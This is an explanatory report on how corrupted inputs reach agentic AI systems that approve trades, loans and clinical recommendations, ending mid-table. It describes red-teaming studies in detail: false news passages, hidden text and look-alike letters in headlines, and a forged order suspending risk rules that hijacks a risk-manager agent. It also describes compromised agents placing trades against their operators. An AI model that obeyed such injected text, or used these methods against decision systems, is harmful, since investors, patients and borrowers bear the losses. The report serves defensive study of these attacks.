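# Agentic AI in trade approval and clinical decision support: how corrupted inputs reach high-stakes decisions

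## What are these systems, and what counts as a corrupted input?

Agentic AI in finance and medicine is software that uses one or more language models to assess data and documents, and then to propose or carry out an action such as a share order, a loan or a course of treatment. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. A developer turns it into an *agent* by giving it a goal, data to read and tools such as a price feed, a search function or a broker's order system. Much of what an agent reads comes from people outside the organisation that runs it. The model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so a false or planted passage in the evidence can change the action the agent proposes or takes.

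An agent needs very little machinery. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built one from 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. They write its daily decision as a function:

$$\pi(m_d, x_d) = (\alpha_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d)$$

On day $d$ the agent receives $m_d$, a table of prices, trading volumes and indicators computed from them, and $x_d$, text from news, social-media posts and company information. It returns an action $\alpha_d$ (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares $q_d$, and two prices at which the broker should close the position, one to take a profit and one to cap a loss. An outsider can't easily alter the prices in $m_d$, but anyone with a public account can try to get a sentence into $x_d$.

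In a *multi-agent system*, several agents with different roles exchange messages before the system issues one decision. An *intermediate output* is any report, score, vote or recommendation that one agent passes to the next, and the system's *topology* is which agents send messages to which others. Designers borrow the roles from trading desks and hospital teams, partly because they hope one agent will catch another's mistake.

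### One trade, from data to order

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trading arrangement as four stages. Analysts read the data, coordinators merge the analysts' reports into a view, controllers apply the risk rules, and executors send the order. Many published designs split the coordinating work between researchers who argue for and against a purchase and a trader or manager who decides.

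Suppose an account holds $100,000, with $4,000 of it already in the shares of one manufacturer, and the owner has capped any single holding at 10%. One morning the news analyst reads a report that the manufacturer has won a large contract and summarises it as good news. The fundamentals analyst, working from the company's accounts, finds the shares fairly priced. The social-media analyst reports enthusiasm. The researchers argue it out, and the trader drafts an order to buy $15,000 of shares. The draft then goes to the risk manager, which serves as the approval gate. Sua and colleagues write the gate as a function too:

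$$(ok_t, o'_t) = \Lambda_t(z_t, \xi_t)$$

$z_t$ is the draft order (or a less specific recommendation to buy or sell), and $\xi_t$ is the context, which covers what the account holds and which limits apply. The gate returns a yes or no, $ok_t$, and an order $o'_t$ that may differ from the draft. In the example, it returns yes and cuts the purchase to $6,000, which brings the holding to the cap. If the account had already held $10,000 of the shares, the gate would have returned no.

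The gate enforces compliance rules and limits on position size, borrowing, liquidity and losses, but it doesn't check whether the contract exists. If the news report was false, the gate has only reduced the mistake from $15,000 to $6,000.

It also matters whether the gate is a language model or an ordinary program, since Sua and colleagues allow either in any role. If ordinary software enforces the 10% cap, the cap is a *hard limit* that no wording in a news item can change. A language model acting as the gate reads text, so wording can sway it just as it can sway the agents before it. A system with no gate ends in what engineers might call a *terminal decision node*, an agent whose output becomes the decision without any further check.

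Published trading systems often lack safeguards enforced outside the language model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic trading designs, 7 of which come with code. None of the 7 enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once the price falls to a set level) outside the model. Four lack a component that their own paper or documentation describes. QuantAgent, a design for high-frequency trading, lacks its risk agent.

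Sua and colleagues also prove that any trading pipeline can be rewritten in their four-stage form and still produce identical orders, provided it passes messages of fixed types, uses only information available at the time, and separates evidence-gathering, merging, risk checks and execution. They place QuantAgent and three other well-known designs (TradingAgents, TradingGroup and ContestTrade) in this class. The theorem lets all four be described in a common notation, but it does not imply that they respond the same way to a false report.

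### One patient, from record to recommendation

Clinical systems have the same basic structure. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) treats a clinical decision as a function that takes a patient's record, a question and sometimes a list of options, and returns an answer. In one case, the patient is a newborn exposed to HIV and the question is what to do next. The right answer is zidovudine, an antiviral drug given here to prevent infection.

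MDAgents (Kim and colleagues, 2024) first grades how complex a case is. It assigns easy cases to a single agent acting as a clinician and harder ones to a team of agents that discusses the case and settles on a joint answer. In MedAgents (Tang and colleagues, 2024), specialist agents discuss each case over several rounds until they agree. MDAgents recommended zidovudine based on the newborn's original record, but it recommended reassurance instead when Sakib and colleagues added a single note that attributed a different view to expert consensus.

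In the trading system that Sua and colleagues tested, separate analysts cover news, accounts and social media, so a false post reaches one analyst directly and the others only through that analyst's report. In MDAgents and MedAgents, every agent reads the same record, so a false sentence in it reaches all of them at once.

The other difference is what a hard limit can prevent. A maximum dose in prescribing software would stop a tenfold overdose, but it would not protect the newborn, because the harmful recommendation was to give no drug.

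### Credit and compliance review

Banks make a third kind of approval, and the gate function fits it with little change. In a loan review, one agent might extract income from bank statements, another estimate the chance of default, and a third compare the proposal with the bank's lending rules. The output is yes, no, or yes to a smaller loan. In a compliance review, the proposed action might be a payment or a new customer account. An agent searches sanctions lists and news reports for the names involved and writes a summary, and the system then clears the case or passes it to an investigator.

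A loan applicant supplies much of the credit file and has a direct interest in the decision. By contrast, strangers write the posts that a trading agent reads, and a clinician's colleagues write most of a patient's record. Compliance has a similar weakness to credit, since the people under review may be able to influence what appears about them online.

### Four kinds of corruption

Corrupted inputs differ in what an attacker has to reach.

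The most familiar kind of corrupted input is an instruction hidden in data. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker places in a model's input to change its output. It is *indirect* when it arrives through material the model reads while working, such as a web page, a retrieved article or the reply from an outside tool. The attacker needs to control only one such document, and the attack works when the model follows the injected text as though it came from the model's operator.

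Wang and Saxena, in their study of fake news, use the term *information injection* for false but ordinary-looking content that contains no instruction. Their standard example is a fabricated report that a chief executive is under arrest. An agent that sells on the report breaks none of its rules, because its operator has told it to treat news as evidence and act on it. They assume a weak attacker, who can post on public channels such as X or Reddit but knows neither the model nor its prompt. From this they argue that no defence can distinguish the fabricated report from a true one of the same form by looking only at the content. Telling them apart requires either evidence from the market itself or a *provenance check*, which verifies where the item came from before the agent uses it.

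That argument is stronger for breaking news than for medicine. A patient's record usually contains symptoms, examination findings and test results that a doubtful opinion can be compared with, and the defence that Sakib and colleagues propose relies on that comparison. When a report says someone was arrested five minutes ago, there may be nothing to compare it with yet.

The two groups also define prompt injection differently. Sakib and colleagues include persuasive false notes. Of the eight attacks they adapted for their main test, six try to persuade the model and two give it an instruction. The fake-news study uses the term for attacks on the model's instructions. The difference matters when comparing their results, because a filter built to detect commands would miss a false clinical opinion that contains none.

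A *compromised agent* is an agent inside the system whose prompt, memory or tools an attacker has altered. The other agents receive whatever it sends as ordinary intermediate output. This attack requires deeper access, but the other agents may be better placed to resist it. Sakib and colleagues point out that when the attack starts in one agent, the others still read clean input and can disagree. Their disagreement does not help if the compromised agent issues the final order. In their review of trading designs, Wang and Saxena add that a compromised trading agent can itself become an attacker, placing small trades meant to provoke reactions from other traders and their software.

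Honest errors can corrupt inputs without an attacker. Clinicians copy earlier notes into new ones, so a mistaken allergy or a diagnosis that a later test ruled out can stay in the record for years. In finance, the equivalent is a misprinted earnings figure or an outdated number from a data vendor. An agent may see the same words whether they were entered by mistake or planted by an attacker. But an attacker chooses the target, direction and timing, and can repeat the attack on every system that reads the same source. A safeguard that searches for signs of malice will miss honest errors, even though a patient given the wrong drug can be harmed either way.

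### Attack success rate

To measure how often corruption works, researchers run a system twice on the same case, once with clean input and once with the corrupted text added. In its simplest form, the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the decision changes:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[D(x_i \oplus a) \neq D(x_i)\big]$$

$D(x_i)$ is the system's decision on clean case $i$, and $\oplus$ means adding the attacker's text $a$ to the input. The bracket equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match. A system whose decision changes in 30 of 100 cases has an attack success rate of 30%.

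The fake-news study uses a version of this rule. Wang and Saxena run the attacked agent ten times for each combination of stock and attack text, and compare the action and number of shares with those of a clean run. Both a cut from 100 shares to 50 and a switch from buying to selling therefore count as successful attacks. Sakib and colleagues count only cases where the system first answered correctly and then switched to the attacker's chosen answer, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

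All these rates are conditional, because the corrupted text is already in the input when the test begins. Sakib and colleagues state that they do not study how it gets into the record, and Sua and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker's posts have passed whatever filter a trading firm uses. The chance of real harm is closer to a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{text gets in}) \times P(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{text is in}) \times P(\text{no later check stops it} \mid \text{decision changed})$$

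The attack success rate estimates the middle term. A rate of 60% does not mean that six in ten attackers would succeed against a working brokerage or hospital. Even a low rate is little reassurance to an operator whose system takes in thousands of unvetted posts a day.

### What is in use now

The products on sale can usefully be divided into those that advise and those that act. Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, offers both. Its existing AI Integration lets a client connect a model such as ChatGPT or Claude, which drafts trade instructions for the client to review and submit. In October 2026 the company announced Autonomous Trading, which lets eligible clients authorise the connected AI to submit orders without asking them to approve each one. The AI works inside a separately funded section of the account.

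Robinhood, a US retail brokerage, moved earlier, opening a trial version of Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026, for shares only at first (Robinhood, 2026). Customers connect an outside agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use other companies' data and services. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million Robinhood customers in all. Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened an agent account and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. A single use may be only a price check, so this figure is not a count of trades.

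The money involved is still small. Robinhood's chief executive said on the 27 October earnings call that customers held over $250 million in agent accounts (*Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, a Chinese translation published by the financial site 金融界). The whole platform holds nearly $400 billion. Dividing the $250 million by the September account total gives roughly $1,700 an account. All of these figures are based on the company's own numbers, and some open accounts may be inactive.

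By the time of that call, customers could also use agent trading inside Robinhood's own app, without connecting an outside program. In this version, manual approval of each trade is on by default, and the customer can turn it off at any time. Until then, the customer performs the gate function. Afterwards, the main remaining barrier is that the agent can trade only with the funds in its dedicated account, which puts a hard limit on the money at stake. A connected outside agent can, however, read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Under the same document, the customer is responsible for every trade the agent places.

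These agents read text that outsiders can influence. In one of Robinhood's sample requests, the agent combines news, social sentiment and recent prices into arguments for and against a share. The add-ons Robinhood announced in September include an $8-a-month service that tracks social-media chatter about thousands of US stocks.

Other firms have set different limits. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its brokerage accounts to outside assistants on 25 August 2026, as PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* reported. Charles Schwab began with a limited pilot, outlined on 15 October, that lets traders connect one AI model. The pilot bars that model from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). Such a bar guards against theft, but protection against a bad order depends on the separate permission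 to trade.

A Wolters Kluwer survey cited in Wang and Saxena's review found that 72% of US banks lack kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting the models' failures. We can infer little from this about how many banks let an agent approve a loan.

In hospitals, the products closest to the patient mostly advise clinicians. Decision-support software suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and the clinician decides. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It doesn't order tests or treatment, but once the clinician signs the draft, any mistake in it enters the record and becomes an input for the next system that reads the record.

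Health care organisations are also adopting agents with wider powers. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, in which 28% of organisations had agentic AI in production and another 44% were piloting or testing it. Of the leaders surveyed, 72% said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Imprivata, which sponsored the survey, sells digital security to hospitals and benefits from alarm about this subject. The figures also cover administrative work, so the 28% does not show how many hospitals use agents to help choose treatments.

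The specialised teams described above are still mostly research designs. Sakib and colleagues tested MDAgents and MedAgents on benchmark cases, not patients, and many of those cases were questions from the US medical licensing examination. None of the seven trading-code releases that Wang and Saxena examined contains code for sending orders to a market. Putting a trading design into live use would take little extra work, though. The most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and Wang and Saxena report that builders copy a few such designs. If a developer connected one of the released systems to a brokerage's order tools, it could place live orders. The only position limits outside the language model would be those the developer or the broker supplied.

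## How does a false report change a single financial agent's decision?

Wang and Saxena's trading agent can follow all its rules and still act on a false report. In its medium-risk setting, the agent should buy or sell when the price trend is clear and either momentum or the news supports the move. Otherwise it should hold, which means leaving the account as it is. If the trend points up, momentum is neutral and there is no important news, the agent should hold. If one piece of good news is added, it should buy under the same rule, whether or not the news is true.

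An injected instruction must make the agent abandon its operator's goal, which is harder than misleading the agent with a false report. Wang and Saxena measured the difference between the two.

### False evidence against false instructions

The experiments covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. The largest test used 25 short false passages, five for each of five ways of corrupting content, and ran each passage ten times on every stock. The passages changed the decision in 61.7% of 3,750 runs.

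| Content of the false passage | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete piece of breaking news | 79.1% |
| A panel of invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence pointing one way | 52.5% |
| A claim that opinion had turned, with no facts | 50.7% |

Another 20 passages tried to override the agent's instructions and changed 13.8% of 3,000 decisions. A quarter of those runs used passages meant to misuse the agent's tools, which could not work as intended because this agent had no tools. Without those runs, the rate is 16.2%, and false information was 3.8 times as effective as injected instructions. With them, it was 4.5 times as effective. The most successful type of instruction, which claimed authority over the agent, changed 22.8% of decisions, less than half the rate of the weakest type of false information.

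Random variation doesn't explain these results. Wang and Saxena reran the clean decisions 150 times with the same small amount of randomness as in the attacks, and none changed. They acknowledge that this check doesn't rule out the possibility that adding any block of text, whatever it contained, might change some decisions. Most of the changes were large. The agent chose a different action in 95% of successful runs and changed the order size by at least 67 shares in the rest.

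A second test varied the event across 990 runs, using 22 invented events of seven kinds: company deals and share issues, management and insider dealing, regulation and law, earnings and analysts' opinions, market structure (such as unusual options trading), the wider economy, and general talk about a stock. Regulatory and legal events changed the most decisions, at 67%, and general talk changed the fewest, at 26%. But a category's average is a poor guide to any one event. Within the regulatory group, a rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an investigation by the US securities regulator changed only 29%.

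A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of weak earnings changed 22%. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the agent owning no shares. Good news can prompt it to buy, but bad news often leaves its decision unchanged at "hold".

An attacker who wants to profit needs to control the direction of the trade as well as disrupt it. In 474 of the 543 successful runs (87%), the agent bought on false good news or sold on false bad news, as intended. In another 60, false bad news led the agent to cancel a purchase it had been about to make. In the remaining nine, the agent's decision moved in the wrong direction.

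### Marks of credibility

Wang and Saxena also varied how the same claim was presented. A report of a chief executive's arrest changed every decision when it cited an official-sounding source and presented the event as breaking news. When they removed either the source or the urgency, the report changed no decisions. Wording that expressed doubt cut the success rate by 60–80%.

The drop from 100% to 0% comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs for each version, and other evidence suggests that it may not hold generally. The merger rumour printed in the study's appendix is labelled unconfirmed, yet friendly merger rumours still changed 78% of decisions. Wang and Saxena also cite work by Lu and Zhang in which the claimed publisher of a news story made no difference to language models' forecasts. The way a false report is presented can determine whether it changes the agent's decision,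 but nobody has shown how often this happens.

The agent did check whether the news was about the right company. When Wang and Saxena gave it a false report about a different company from the one it was deciding on, only 7% of its decisions changed. Most of those changes involved related technology companies.

### What the agent was about to do

The effect of a false passage can depend heavily on what the agent would have decided without it. The panel of invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would otherwise have bought. "Held" here refers to the agent's decision, not to whether it already owned shares.

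Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the other evidence in the prompt. A false panel can supply a reason to trade when the real indicators give none, but it can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators already support. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. The panel printed in their paper recommends buying, so an agent that was already about to buy could accept the false data completely without changing its decision. That run would still count as a failed attack in the attack success rate.

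Breaking-news claims changed 69% of hold decisions and 100% of buy decisions, because a serious accusation gives the agent a reason to cancel a purchase that the price data support.

When the agent already owned the stock, it chose to sell even on clean input. A false report that also led it to sell could not count as a change, so the measured success rate of 0% does not show that the agent was safe.

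The operator's settings also affected how often false reports changed the agent's decisions. In a test on five stocks, the rate was 70% in the aggressive setting, 55% in the medium setting and 28% in the conservative one. In the conservative setting, false reports changed none of the decisions on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but 70% of those on the two it would have bought. Telling an agent to trade only when it is confident therefore gives little protection on stocks it already feels sure about buying.

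### Which stock

Success depended more on the stock than on the method of corruption. The average success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, but only from 51% to 79% across the five methods.

Much of the difference between stocks seems to come from the agent's clean decision. The ten stocks it would have held averaged 68%, and the five it would have bought averaged 48%. Microsoft was one of the ten but had a rate of only 34%, so the clean decision can't be the whole explanation. The main test also covered only one trading day, with one clean decision per stock, so it can't separate the effect of the company from the effect of its situation that day. Amazon and Tesla moved from "hold" to "buy" in a test on another date, so Microsoft's 34% may not be a lasting property of its shares.

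### One order and its money value

The study's trading simulation gives enough detail to build an example, though the study does not publish a log of a single decision and its cost. The agent has $10,000 of a customer's money and can borrow another $10,000. Suppose a share costs $160, slightly above its recent average prices, while momentum is neutral and there is no important news. Given this input, the agent holds and places no order.

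The news text then includes an attacker's post, which claims that several sources have seen large investors buying. The agent now has an upward trend and supporting news, so it orders 100 shares for $16,000. It had enough buying power for 125 shares and owned nothing else, so the order satisfies every rule in its prompt. If the price falls by 5%, the loss is $800, or 8% of the customer's own money.

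The share price and number of shares are invented, but the size of the order is realistic. In the simulation, each false report that favoured buying led the agent to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, most of the $20,000 available.

Whether the false reports made or lost money depended on the market. Wang and Saxena ran the agent over two months of real prices for six stocks. A single false report made little difference, leaving the account on average $30 better off after false good news and $125 better off after false bad news. When they repeated the false reports throughout the period, bad news lowered the average final value of an account by $309 and good news raised it by $1,309. One stock, the chip-maker Micron, produced most of that gain.

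The agent also took risks with the accounts that gained, which their owners had not chosen. False good news increased the largest fall from an account's peak value by an average of 7.9 percentage points. A customer who looked only at the final balance might think the agent had done well.

### Larger models and other vendors

Wang and Saxena tested whether more capable models would detect a suspicious report by trying five of their strongest passages on five stocks with two larger OpenAI models.

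| Model | Breaking news | Opinion claim | False indicators | Several sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The averages count breaking news twice, because two of the five passages were of that type.

GPT-4o resisted the false indicators and the claims attributed to several sources. Wang and Saxena attribute this to a contradiction it found when comparing them with the real indicators in its prompt. A report of an arrest contradicts nothing in the prompt, and it still worked 93% of the time. If they are right, greater capability helps mainly when the agent already has the evidence that exposes the falsehood.

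GPT-5 resisted breaking news much better than GPT-4o, and the arrest report did not change its decisions on the two stocks it would otherwise have held. But the false indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions and none of GPT-4o's. That 60% could reflect a few unusual cases, because the test used one passage and five stocks, with three runs for each stock. The test still shows that moving to a reasoning model did not remove the problem. It is weak evidence about the newest models, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year before the study.

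The comparison between vendors also exposed a problem with how researchers run these tests. Wang and Saxena put the false passage after the real news in most of their experiments, under a label that marked it as adversarial. In this test they also placed it first, as an ordinary headline with no label. They used 12 of their strongest passages on three stocks.

| Model | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
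| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the false report when it was labelled, but changed nearly half its decisions when the report was unlabelled. A bank that chose this model based on the labelled test would not have had the protection it expected. The two versions differed in both label and position, so the test can't separate their effects. The result also suggests that the main figure of 62% may be too low for real attacks, because no attacker would label a false report.

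### What a small agent and a short period leave out

Wang and Saxena argue that news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes and that private investors won't pay for slow, expensive models, so they chose a cheap model and a single call. But their agent decides from daily prices, and in the simulation its orders wait for the next market opening, so it has hours to look for a second report.

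The agent cannot look for confirmation of a report because it has no search tool. The ChatGPT and Claude models that some brokers let customers connect could, in principle, search for confirmation before placing an order. They could also find more false posts, so a search tool might make the result better or worse. The agent also works alone, and the same passages had much less effect on some teams of agents.

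The study covers less of the market than its number of runs suggests. The 3,750 runs in the main test repeat 25 passages on 15 stocks on one day. The event test used the next trading day, and only the simulation followed the agent through the full two months. The data include no market crash or long decline. Wang and Saxena treat the 15 stocks as the independent cases when they calculate the uncertainty around their two best passages. Both passages changed every decision on all 15 stocks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100%.

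They also tested whether adding other news to the feed would weaken the effect of a false report. Even with up to 240 other headlines, the false report still changed every decision on the three stocks they tried. But the other headlines were invented items about the wider economy, and none contradicted the report. A real company would probably deny that police had arrested its chief executive, and the study didn't test how the agent would respond to a denial.

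### Attacks that alter real news

For *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a program that makes small changes to real news articles, such as altering a figure, cause or tone. The program keeps a version only if it stays close to the original and a detector doesn't flag it. It also learns from the agent's responses which types of change work best. They tested it on a Bitcoin-trading agent with a memory, adding false articles every day for 60 days in March and April 2023.

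The agent's decision differed from the clean run on 16 of 60 days (26.67%). Part of the attack altered the agent's own prompt, for example to make it overconfident or more afraid of losses, which an outsider who can only post news could not do. Without that part, the decision differed on 14 days (23.33%), which is the fairer figure to compare with Wang and Saxena's 62%.

Several differences could explain why it is lower. Liu and colleagues made subtle changes, while many of Wang and Saxena's reports were dramatic. The two studies also used different assets and agents, and Liu and colleagues don't name the language model behind theirs. One changed decision can also influence later ones through the agent's memory, so the 60 days are not 60 independent tests.

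Getting the agent to read false news was not enough to change its decisions. False articles made up 69% of what the agent retrieved under the full attack and 73% under a competing method, but the competing method changed the decision on only nine days. Returns are a poor measure of harm here, as in the stock simulation. The agent made 23.50% without an attack and 22.27% under the full attack, but it earned more under each of the three competing attacks than it did without one.

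Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, attacked a trading system in which the language model has a much narrower job. The model, FinBERT, scores headlines from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and ordinary software makes the trade. For each stock, the software combines a price forecast with the scores:

$$\Sigma = w_p\,\Delta + w_n\,\bar{s}$$

$\Delta$ is the predicted change in price, $\bar{s}$ is the average headline score over the past seven days, and $w_p$ and $w_n$ are weights that add up to 1. The system buys if $\Sigma$ is above a set threshold. If $\Sigma$ is below the negative of that threshold, the system sells short, which is a bet that the price will fall.

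Researchers altered headlines about one stock on one day in ways a human reader would not see. In one version, they replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, and the system failed to match 99.1% of the headlines to the right stock. In the other, they added hidden negative text, which flipped 65.6% of the scores between good and bad.

In the example of nine headlines about the chip-maker Nvidia, the hidden text moved the day's average score from +0.50 to −0.89. Because the system averages over seven days, this lowers $\bar{s}$ by about 0.2 on the day of the attack and keeps it lower for the next six. The software can then sell because of this wrong input, even though no language model makes the decision to sell.

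Rizvani and colleagues started the system with $1 million and ran it over 14 months, repeating the test for every available combination of stock and day. Without altered headlines, the system returned 19.22%. One day of altered headlines reduced this by an average of 3.67 percentage points with the substituted letters and 3.18 points with the hidden text, or roughly $37,000 and $32,000. In the worst case, the attack lowered the return by 17.7 points, and in the best case it raised the return by 4.58 points. The effects are so large because one changed trade alters how much money is available for all later trades.

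The system stayed profitable on average, so its owner might never notice the loss. Rizvani and colleagues assume that the trading firm doesn't clean the text before the model reads it. Software that removes hidden text and standardises letters could stop both versions of the attack, but it wouldn't stop a plainly written false report.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that chooses its own tools, a kind that Wang and Saxena left out. The agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks for a month. It returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with false news, so it did worse with false news than with none. Real news also led it to put more of its money into a single stock, which increased its exposure to any report about that stock.

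A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.83% with false news and had much smaller falls in value along the way. On average, it had only 27% of its money invested, compared with 69% for the first agent. Yan and colleagues compare it with the first agent's run without false news, so the results don't show how much the false news affected the second agent's return. They argue that the limits built into its procedure kept it stable, and that the false reports still influenced its decisions.

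### Loans and compliance checks

All four studies test trading systems, so their success rates cannot be applied to an agent that reviews loans or payments, though the same mechanism could operate there. Suppose a bank refuses any loan that would take an applicant's monthly repayments above 35% of income. It should refuse an applicant who earns $3,000 a month and would owe $1,200 a month, or 40% of income. If a forged payslip leads the agent to record an income of $4,000, the ratio falls to 30% and the loan passes. Ordinary software could enforce the 35% limit perfectly and still approve the loan, because the agent gave it the wrong income.

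A better model would probably help only if something else in the file contradicts the payslip. For example, if the applicant's bank statements show deposits of $3,000, a capable model could notice the conflict, as GPT-4o may have done with the false indicators. There would be no conflict to notice if the applicant had forged the statements too.

The effect of a false report should also depend on what the agent would have decided without it. A false income changes nothing for an applicant the bank would have approved anyway, so a test of mostly strong applications would make a lending agent look safer than it is. The useful test cases are applications close to the bank's limit.

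In a compliance check, the direction of the error depends on who plants the text. A rival could invent a fraud story to delay a company's payments, while the company might publish favourable articles to make a true one harder to find. The bank can usually release a delayed payment later, but it may not be able to recover one it should have stopped. Banks do have more time to check information than traders reacting to news. A lender, for example, can often wait a day for an employer to confirm a salary.

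## How does a corrupted message travel through a team of trading agents?

In a team of trading agents, a false report has to get past more than one agent before it becomes an order. It usually enters through an analyst that reads outside text. Other agents may then summarise the analyst's work, debate it, vote on it or check it against risk rules, and any of these steps could stop the report. If the manufacturer's contract in the earlier example was invented, it entered through the news analyst, and no later agent, including the risk manager, stopped it.

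Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, measured both steps. They built a team based on TradingAgents, with analysts, two opposing researchers, a trader, and a risk manager that issues the final decision. The senior agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The team made one decision a day on each of five assets (Bitcoin and the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) over 61 trading days from January to March 2026, or 305 decisions in all. These dates fall after the model's training data ends, so the model could not have learned the subsequent prices in training.

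The attacker in this study wants a particular decision, either "buy" or "sell". The attack success rate is the share of days on which the attack produced that decision, counting only days when the clean team decided something else. This is stricter than Wang and Saxena's rule, which counts any change in the decision. For example, if the attacker wants a "sell" but only turns a "buy" into a "hold", the attack counts as a success only under Wang and Saxena's rule.

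### Success by role

| Agent attacked | What the attacker did | Target: sell | Target: buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaced 10% of its articles with false ones | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media analyst | Added instructions to 10% of its posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Rewrote its prompt to argue for the target | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Rewrote its prompt to reverse the analysts' conclusion | 18.0% | 13.8% |
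| Risk manager | Added a false order suspending the risk rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Anyone who can publish online could attempt the attacks on the analysts, but the other three attacks require access to an agent inside the firm's system. Because the table compares five different attacks by attackers with different levels of access, it can't show which role is weakest.

The attacker's success rate at producing a purchase rose from 19.1% to 28.4% when the false share of the news increased from 10% to 40%, but only to 30.6% when it reached 80%. This may be partly because the other analysts still read clean data. The false articles also kept the numerical sentiment scores of the articles they replaced, so a very positive article could have a near-neutral score, and a model might detect the mismatch.

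As with the single agent, the attack's success depended a lot on what the team was about to do. Without an attack, the team never bought Tesla, and false news got it to buy on only 4.9% of days. It already bought Microsoft on most days, and false news got it to buy on 54.5% of the rest. When the attacker wanted a sale, the attack worked more often for Tesla (56.2%) than for Microsoft (10.3%). Some of these percentages are based on about 20 days.

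The persuasive researcher was more effective at pushing the team towards buying, while the attacks on the analysts and the trader were slightly more effective at pushing it towards selling. Na and colleagues attribute both results to the team's lean towards buying. They suggest that when an optimistic team still decides not to buy, that decision is hard to change with false data, but that an optimistic model also accepts arguments for buying easily. Because this explanation uses the same lean to account for opposite results, it remains a guess until someone tests it.

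Hijacking the trader had the lowest success rate, even though the trader sits one step from the end. The intact risk manager after it may have rejected its proposals, but the experiment did not isolate that effect. When the researchers repeated a sample of 50 decisions three times, success rates differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points between repetitions. The gap between the hijacked trader and the false news is therefore only weak evidence of a real difference, but the gap between either of them and the hijacked risk manager is large enough to be meaningful.

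### Why the risk manager failed almost every time

The attack on the risk manager combined three advantages. The attacker could write directly into the agent's input, the text claimed the authority of a senior officer, and the agent made the final decision. Na and colleagues do not attribute the 96–99% to the role of risk manager, and their design can't separate the three causes. Separating them would take further runs, such as giving the same false order to an agent in the middle of the team or adding another check after the risk manager.

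No later agent could repair the damage because the risk manager made the final decision. Once it had followed the false order, the analysts' clean reports and the researchers' debate had no effect on the outcome. If a single language model both enforces the rules and makes the final decision, one successful attack removes both protections, even though designers may think of a risk manager as the safest place to put that decision.

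A hard limit on order size would have reduced the possible loss without changing the success rate, which the study bases only on whether the decision was to buy, sell or hold.

The same weakness can arise in a team without a formal risk manager. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a compliance agent that passes a corrupted approval to the coordinating agent, which forwards it without rechecking it.

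### Four ways to connect three analysts

To study whether a corrupted message survives once it has entered the team, Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts, who covered market data, news and social media. They always attacked one analyst and varied only what happened to the three reports afterwards.

In the *centralised* topology, one decision agent reads all three analysts' reports and averages them. In the *linear* topology, the agents pass their work along a chain. In the *hybrid* topology, each analyst reads the others' reports and revises its own before the decision agent averages them. The *decentralised* topology has no decision agent, and the analysts decide by majority vote.

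Na and colleagues summarise the expected differences in an Adversarial Signal Preservation Score (APS):

$$\text{APS} = \frac{1}{1+k}\,(1-p)$$

Here $k$ is the number of extra stages that combine or revise the reports before the decision, and $p$ is 1 if the team votes and 0 otherwise. The centralised team ($k=0$) scores 1, the chain ($k=1$) scores 0.5, and the hybrid ($k=2$) scores 0.33. A team that votes scores 0 whatever $k$ is. The formula assumes that each extra stage dilutes a corrupted report and that a majority vote discards it altogether.

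| Topology | APS | False news, sell | False news, buy | Hijacked market analyst, sell | Hijacked market analyst, buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised (vote) | 0 | 0.7% | 44.2% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Hybrid | 0.33 | 1.7% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 45.1% |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5.2% | 41.6% | 24.0% | 57.8% |
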